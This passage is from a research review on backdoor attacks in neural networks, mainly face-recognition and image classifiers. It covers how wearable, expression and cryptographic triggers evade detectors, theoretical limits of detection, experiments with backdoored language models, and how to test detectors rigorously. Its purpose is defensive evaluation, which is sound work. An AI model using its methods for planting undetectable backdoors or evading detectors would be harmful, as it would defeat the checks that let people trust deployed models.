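The test compares faces in an open-set way, and its thresholds came from a separate collection of faces. However, the impostor and the victim were both in the backdoored network's training set, so the results don't show how well the method works when either is someone the network wasn't trained on. Unnervik and colleagues also don't describe any cover samples or report whether the trigger worked for other people. On traffic signs, a trigger made without cover samples worked on many other classes. Both triggers were fixed patterns, so the test doesn't cover sample-specific triggers, although the method doesn't require the trigger to look the same each time.

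Model pairing is also one of two detectors in Unnervik's doctoral thesis, *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (2024). The other learns how the weights of clean networks are distributed and checks whether an unknown network's weights fit that distribution. Like BARBIE, this second detector needs clean networks. Comparing weights doesn't itself require a list of classes, but Unnervik and colleagues classify the 2022 paper on this approach as closed-set work.

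### Sunglasses, hats and false moustaches

Attackers can wear an object in front of a camera more easily than they can paste pixels into the image it captures. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, search a trained network for such wearable triggers. They test closed-set classification, where the classes are 1,283 people from YouTube Faces.

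For each person *t*, the method first looks for a pattern *v* that makes the network classify any face as *t*. It minimises the average over clean pictures of

*L*(*f*(*x* + *v*), *t*) + *λ*₁ TV(*v*) + *λ*₂ ‖*v*‖₁,

where *L* is the classification error, TV(*v*) penalises patterns with many edges, and the last term penalises patterns spread over the whole picture. The result is usually a coloured blob that nobody could wear. The method then takes a collection of real accessories, finds the position and size at which each one best matches the blob, and pastes it onto clean faces. If an accessory makes the network assign more than 80% of these faces to *t*, the method reports a backdoor.

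Raj and colleagues planted 50 backdoors triggered by sunglasses, bow ties, moustaches, hats and masks. When they gave the method the target person, its top five guesses included an object of the right type and colour in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for trying every object at many positions. The method was worse at detecting whether a network had a backdoor at all. In tests with ten clean and ten backdoored networks, it caught 94% of the backdoored ones but also flagged half of the clean ones. If one network in twenty had a backdoor, it would flag about ten clean networks for every backdoored one.

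Raj and colleagues interpret the false alarms as accidental backdoors. That is plausible, since a network that identifies most people in a certain red hat as the same person is unsafe even if nobody intended it. But under that interpretation, an alarm is only weak evidence that an attacker has tampered with the network.

The method would probably miss a source-specific trigger, because it requires an object to work on more than 80% of faces. Sunglasses that worked only for one impostor would affect a tiny fraction of them.

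The objects in these tests were also digital images laid over photographs. Real sunglasses tilt with the head and reflect the light, so they never look exactly like the trigger used in training. *Trembling triggers* points out that earlier attacks on face recognition used identical triggers in training and testing, and that their success in practice depends on how the network responds to inexact copies of the trigger.

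Worn objects can also cause false alarms in a detector that checks incoming pictures. Sunglasses hide part of the face, so they can change an honest person's embedding even in a clean network. Model pairing gives some evidence of this. Pairs of clean networks flagged between 13% and 31% of pictures with a pasted pattern, at the threshold that flagged 5% of clean pictures. The pattern may not be the only cause, because the clean pictures came from a different collection.

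### Smiles and photo filters

*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) used changes to the face itself as triggers. It tested four photo-app filters, which made the face look older or younger, or added makeup or a smile. It also tested four natural expressions: a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth. The networks classified ten people, so this was closed-set recognition too.

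The filters changed between 78% and 88% of each picture, far more than the small pattern Neural Cleanse searches for. Neural Cleanse identified the wrong target in seven of the eight networks, about as many errors as you would expect from guessing at random among ten people.

When Sarkar and colleagues set STRIP to flag 1% of clean pictures, it caught none of the pictures with filters. The size of the trigger may not be the reason, because the filter attacks took their poisoned pictures from one person and aimed to work only for that person, and STRIP often misses such source-specific triggers even when they are small. The facial expressions are a cleaner test of size because they were meant to work for everyone. STRIP caught between 0% and 30% of the pictures with those triggers.

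Each of those percentages comes from ten triggered pictures, so 30% means three pictures. The backdoors were also unreliable. With the larger amount of poison, the expressions activated them in six to nine of the ten pictures, and STRIP can't be expected to detect a backdoor that stays inactive.

If a smile is the trigger and the system identifies everyone who smiles as the victim, a tester using ordinary holiday photographs will soon notice. To avoid this, an attacker would need an unusual expression, or a smile that triggers the backdoor for only one person.

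### Asking vision-language models

A detector can also examine only the picture, without using the face network. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) give each picture to five vision-language models, which take images as input and produce text. They prompt each model to check for stickers, unnatural make-up, digitally inserted glasses, noise and similar signs of editing. Their system, TrueBiometric, flags a picture if at least three models detect something suspicious.

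Wahida and colleagues designed and tested their method to identify people from a fixed set. But the detection step doesn't use that set, so it could run unchanged in an open-set system.

On two collections of celebrity faces, the vote caught all 27 poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged six of 173 clean ones. But 27 is a small sample, and a detector that misses one poisoned picture in ten would still have about a 6% chance of catching them all. The models differed widely. On one collection, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48% of the clean pictures and missed three of the ten poisoned ones. GPT-4.1 did better than the vote, with no mistakes on either collection.

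The prompt lists the kinds of trigger that the experimenters used, including make-up. It gives a model no reason to flag a natural smile or real sunglasses, and a model that flagged real accessories would stop many honest people.

TrueBiometric then alters each flagged picture until a clean classifier assigns it to the correct person, and Wahida and colleagues report that this always worked. But the procedure requires the person's correct identity as an input, which is what a recognition system is supposed to determine. It also allows every pixel in the face pictures to change by more than half the full brightness range, so a correct classification is weak evidence that the trigger is gone.

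### Frames from the same video

Both Raj and colleagues and Guo and colleagues used YouTube Faces, which consists of video frames. Frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. If one goes into the training set and another into the test set, the network hardly has to recognise the person in new conditions. Raj and colleagues set aside ten pictures per person for testing and trained on the rest. They don't mention keeping all frames from a video in the same set, so their networks' 98% accuracy on clean pictures may be too optimistic.

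The effect would be less direct for CCA-UD, which looks for poison among the training pictures but also needs known clean pictures. For these, Guo and colleagues kept a tenth of each person's pictures out of training. If those pictures came from separate videos, they tested the detector under new conditions. If they came from the same videos, they resembled the training pictures far more closely than a defender could normally expect, and the very low false positive rate on faces might not hold elsewhere.

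The frames also make clustering easier, however the experimenters divide them, because hundreds of nearly identical frames easily supply the 20 neighbouring points that DBSCAN needs for a cluster. Most people in MegaFace have too few pictures to form a cluster, so with Guo and colleagues' settings, CCA-UD would treat all their pictures as outliers and flag them as poisoned.

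## Can any detector be universal, and what would a convincing test require?

Guo and colleagues call CCA-UD universal, and Li, Wang and colleagues use the same word for CEPA. The word can mean that a detector caught every attack its designers tried, that it catches every attack that meets a stated condition, or that it catches every possible attack.

Guo and colleagues come close to the unconditional claim when they say that CCA-UD can reveal poisoned data whatever the labels, the trigger or the amount of poison. But their argument assumes that poisoned pictures share features that cause errors when added to clean pictures. They call this a general characteristic of poisoned samples and support it with experiments, not a proof. They also assume that the attacker only tampers with the data and that the defender trains the network.

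CEPA's condition is that the trigger causes a large, nearly constant shift at some layer. Li, Wang and colleagues note that there are uncountably many ways to put a trigger into a digital picture, so nobody could build a separate detector for each. For the same reason, their tests with four triggers on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100 can't establish much without an argument that other triggers also meet the condition.

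### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that a detector that knows nothing about the attacker can't be universal unless the data can take very few different values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so that exception doesn't apply to image classifiers.

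In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto cat pictures from ImageNet without changing the labels. A network trained on the resulting dataset leaned towards "cat" whenever a picture of something else contained a hat. But an unpoisoned dataset might also contain many cats in hats. If the pictures and labels are the same in both datasets, a detector has to give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

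Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet network predict "tennis ball", and Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which antlers had a similar effect for the deer class on CIFAR-10.

This argument applies directly to image classifiers, but it is most persuasive for clean-label attacks. Stop signs with yellow squares and the label "speed limit" are unlikely to appear in an honest dataset. A detector can use that fact, but only by assuming something about honest datasets, which is Khaddaj and colleagues' point. They find such an assumption behind every family of defences they examine. Some defences assume that poisoned and clean images have separable representations. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned images don't improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker can use each assumption to work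 out how to make the defence fail.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who trains a network for a customer. The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the network and treats part of each input as the message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the normal prediction.

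Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored network and the original differ, even if they can read the weights. This holds for any original network. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and CEPA all search for inputs or changes to inputs that activate a backdoor, so they couldn't find this one. But Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the checker itself, and a defender who examines the network's structure might notice it. The guarantee also doesn't cover BARBIE's search, which looks for internal vectors instead of inputs.

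The signature is also an extreme case of a sample-specific trigger. It is valid for only one message, so it should fail when moved to a picture with a different message. Seeing many triggered pictures also doesn't help anyone make another.

Their second construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed while the output layer is trained. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, and distinguishing them from untampered ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

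The attacker here uses the simplest possible trigger, adding the same secret pattern to every input. Anyone who has seen one triggered input can reuse the pattern. The guarantee covers only inspection of the network, so it doesn't show that a detector for incoming pictures would fail.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept. The image networks in the detector tests have many layers, all of which change during training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They also think attackers who only poison data probably can't achieve this kind of undetectability.

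Later work has extended the result, with reservations:

- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program so that its workings stay hidden. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) says that the form of obfuscation this needs remains impractical.
- *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that defences that inspect the weights failed against its backdoor in modern networks. It has a formal proof only for an idealised setting.
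- *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out a weakness in the 2022 construction with random weights: someone without the secret can find equally effective changes to the input, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

Undetectable backdoors have so far been proven to exist for some simple networks, and there is a serious possibility that they also exist for the networks people use.

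### When is defence possible?

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the network and must judge one incoming input. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function *f*.
2. Chance picks one input *x*\* from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that differs from *f* on *x*\*, but on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs overall.
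4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, and must say which.

If computing time doesn't matter, whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender can win almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1 divided by this dimension, and otherwise can't. With a VC dimension of ten million, for example, the defender can do so only if the backdoor changes the function's output on far fewer than one in ten million ordinary inputs.

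A trigger that almost never occurs in natural pictures might satisfy that. The defender labels a sample of ordinary inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions' outputs on the suspicious input. The sample is unlikely to contain the trigger, so the new function shouldn't have the backdoor. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the answer more reliable.

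This general method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists if an algorithm can efficiently learn every function in the class from examples, which is not guaranteed for deep networks. They also prove, assuming that obfuscation is possible, that no fast defence works for the class of all reasonably small circuits. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but an attacker could build it deliberately.

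The game also picks its trigger at random, while a real attacker on CIFAR-10 picks the patch or trains the generator. Christiano and colleagues include this restriction because an attacker who could choose *x*\* could hide a backdoor too easily. Their positive results therefore don't show that a defender can catch a trigger the attacker chose.

Detection has been proven to work under certain conditions for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the tree is reasonably small and inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check whether the input took unusually many questions to classify. This works because a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of a long series of questions, which ordinary inputs seldom reach.

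### Does a detector need to catch every possible attack?

The natural reply to these results is that a practical detector only needs to catch attacks that someone could carry out and would want to use. Pichler and colleagues allow for this, saying that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

Which attacks are possible depends on the attacker's access. In Guo and colleagues' work on CCA-UD, the defender trains the network, so the attacker can't add a signature checker or tamper with the random numbers. Zhang and colleagues let BARBIE's attacker control the data, structure and weights, so that attacker could use Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, at least on networks where those constructions apply. The reply therefore works better for CCA-UD than for BARBIE.

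*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives the reply some theoretical support. Suppose an attacker teaches a network a secret rule for recognising triggers, using only the labels of poisoned examples. The trained network responds to triggers and ignores other inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

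Kaneko tested this on four language models with sequences of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on one position in the sequence, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all the positions using random secret weights, both sides did no better than guessing.

The proof doesn't depend on the type of network, so it should cover image classifiers too. But it concerns recovering the rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists, and the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which most defenders don't have. It also excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs, so it doesn't seem to cover the input-aware attack or SSDT, which train a trigger generator together with the classifier.

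The other part of the reply is that an attack that evades the detector would no longer be useful. BARBIE relies on this idea, but its scores moved in opposite directions for different kinds of attack. An attack's need to be useful therefore evidently doesn't determine what the backdoor looks like inside the network.

Khaddaj and colleagues make the connection more precise. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. If *g*(*k*) is the network's average output on pictures with a feature after training on exactly *k* such pictures, the feature's strength is

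*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the effect of one more example. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, so they see no reason for a defender to prefer finding the trigger. A feature can be any yes-or-no property of a picture, which in principle includes "a box on a stop sign", so the definition has room for source-specific triggers.

Their detector has theoretical guarantees under this assumption, but measuring strength directly takes a lot of computation. They trained 100,000 networks to illustrate it for one red square on CIFAR-10. The detector itself uses an approximation.

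### What does a perfect score show?

A test can support a conditional claim, but small tests support it less than their perfect scores suggest. If a detector misses a fraction *p* of attacks, the chance that it catches *n* independent attacks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Backdoored networks tested, with none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
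|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 320 | 0.9% |

SCAn identified the target class in all four backdoored MegaFace networks, but that result is compatible with a detector that misses half of all such networks. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 backdoored networks for each attack on each dataset, so a perfect score there is much stronger evidence. If a detector missed none of 320 networks, the number Tang and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.9%.

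The number of backdoored networks tested matters more than the number of pictures. Sending 2,000 triggered pictures through one backdoored network gives a precise estimate for that network but covers only one backdoor.

These bounds also hold only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If one real attack in ten uses an untested kind of trigger, and the detector misses all of those attacks, its overall miss rate is at least 10%, however many networks the test included.

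Guo and colleagues tested CCA-UD on five kinds of trigger. These aren't a random sample of all kinds, since researchers tend to test attacks that are well known and have published code. Even if they were, and CCA-UD's results on all five counted as successes, up to 45% of kinds might still defeat it.

### A test of the conditional claim

Before running any tests, the designers should write down the condition an attack must meet, the attacker's access and what counts as a backdoor. Otherwise they can excuse any failure by saying the attack didn't meet the condition. They also need to decide whether flagging a network for a natural trigger, such as deer antlers, counts as a false alarm.

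The test should then combine every kind of trigger with every task. Guo and colleagues tested their source-specific and warp triggers only on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues came closer. They tested source-specific and input-aware triggers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNette and traffic signs, but included no other sample-specific attack and no face task.

A convincing test would hide some of the triggers and tasks from the detector's designers until they have fixed every setting. For example, they could tune the detector on patch triggers in pictures of digits, then run it unchanged on faces with input-aware triggers. Ideally, somebody else would choose the hidden combinations. BARBIE's settings, by contrast, differed by dataset. The maximum widening of the normal ranges was 1 for digits, 0.75 for CIFAR-10, 0.35 for ImageNette and 0.45 for traffic signs.

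Thresholds may have to change between tasks, but the rule for setting them should stay fixed and use only clean material. Zhang and colleagues got extremely poor results when they ran older detectors with their published thresholds, so they set new ones using 30% of the clean networks and 30% of the backdoored ones. This gave the older detectors an advantage, because a real defender has no examples of the attack. BARBIE's own ranges came only from clean networks.

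The experimenters also have to check that each trigger is as specific as they claim. For source-specific triggers, they should report how often the trigger works on other classes, and for sample-specific ones, they should run the swap test. The source-specific attacks should include harder ones like those in *CASSOCK*. It also helps to check that the backdoor works at all, because failing to detect one that rarely works is weak evidence about a detector. Zhang and colleagues tried to make source-specific versions of two attacks designed to evade detectors, but success rates were as low as 1.91% on CIFAR-10 and 3.52% on traffic signs.

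The main score should be the worst result across all combinations, because an average can hide a complete failure. The table shows the fraction of networks with input-aware backdoors that three detectors caught in tests by Zhang and colleagues, where all triggers had the same target class. FreeEagle is an earlier detector that, like BARBIE, needs no pictures.

| Detector | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette | Traffic signs | Average |
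|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 48.91% | 6.54% | 65.19% | 98.35% | 54.75% |
| FreeEagle | 17.95% | 32.79% | 58.38% | 98.45% | 51.89% |
| BARBIE | 99.89% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.97% |

Someone who tested ABS or FreeEagle only on traffic signs would have thought the problem was solved. BARBIE averaged 95.9% across the 16 combinations of source-specific trigger and dataset, but scored 83.95% for a faint blended pattern on CIFAR-10.

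Measuring worst-case performance requires many networks, because the worst result in a small test may be due to chance. To put a 95% confidence upper bound of 1% on the miss rate for one combination of trigger type and task, a detector has to catch 299 backdoored networks out of 299. Five trigger types and five tasks would require 7,475 such networks. For all 25 bounds to hold jointly with 95% confidence, a simple correction raises the number to 619 per combination, or about 15,500 in total. Zhang and colleagues tested more than 10,000 networks, so this is realistic for small pictures, though large face networks would require far more resources.

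Finally, the test needs attackers who know how the detector works. Khaddaj and colleagues note that such attackers have already beaten defences that depend on separable representations. BARBIE caught an average of 99.98% of networks with backdoors designed to evade it, but its own designers built those attacks. An outside team with a fixed budget would have more reason to find a weakness. The team should attack the quantity the detector measures, stay within the access the condition allows, and report how much accuracy and attack success it loses by evading detection.

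The 95% bounds don't apply to this part of the test, because these attackers look for the detector's weakest point instead of drawing attacks at random. A failed attempt shows only that one team, with the budget it had, didn't find an attack that evades the detector.
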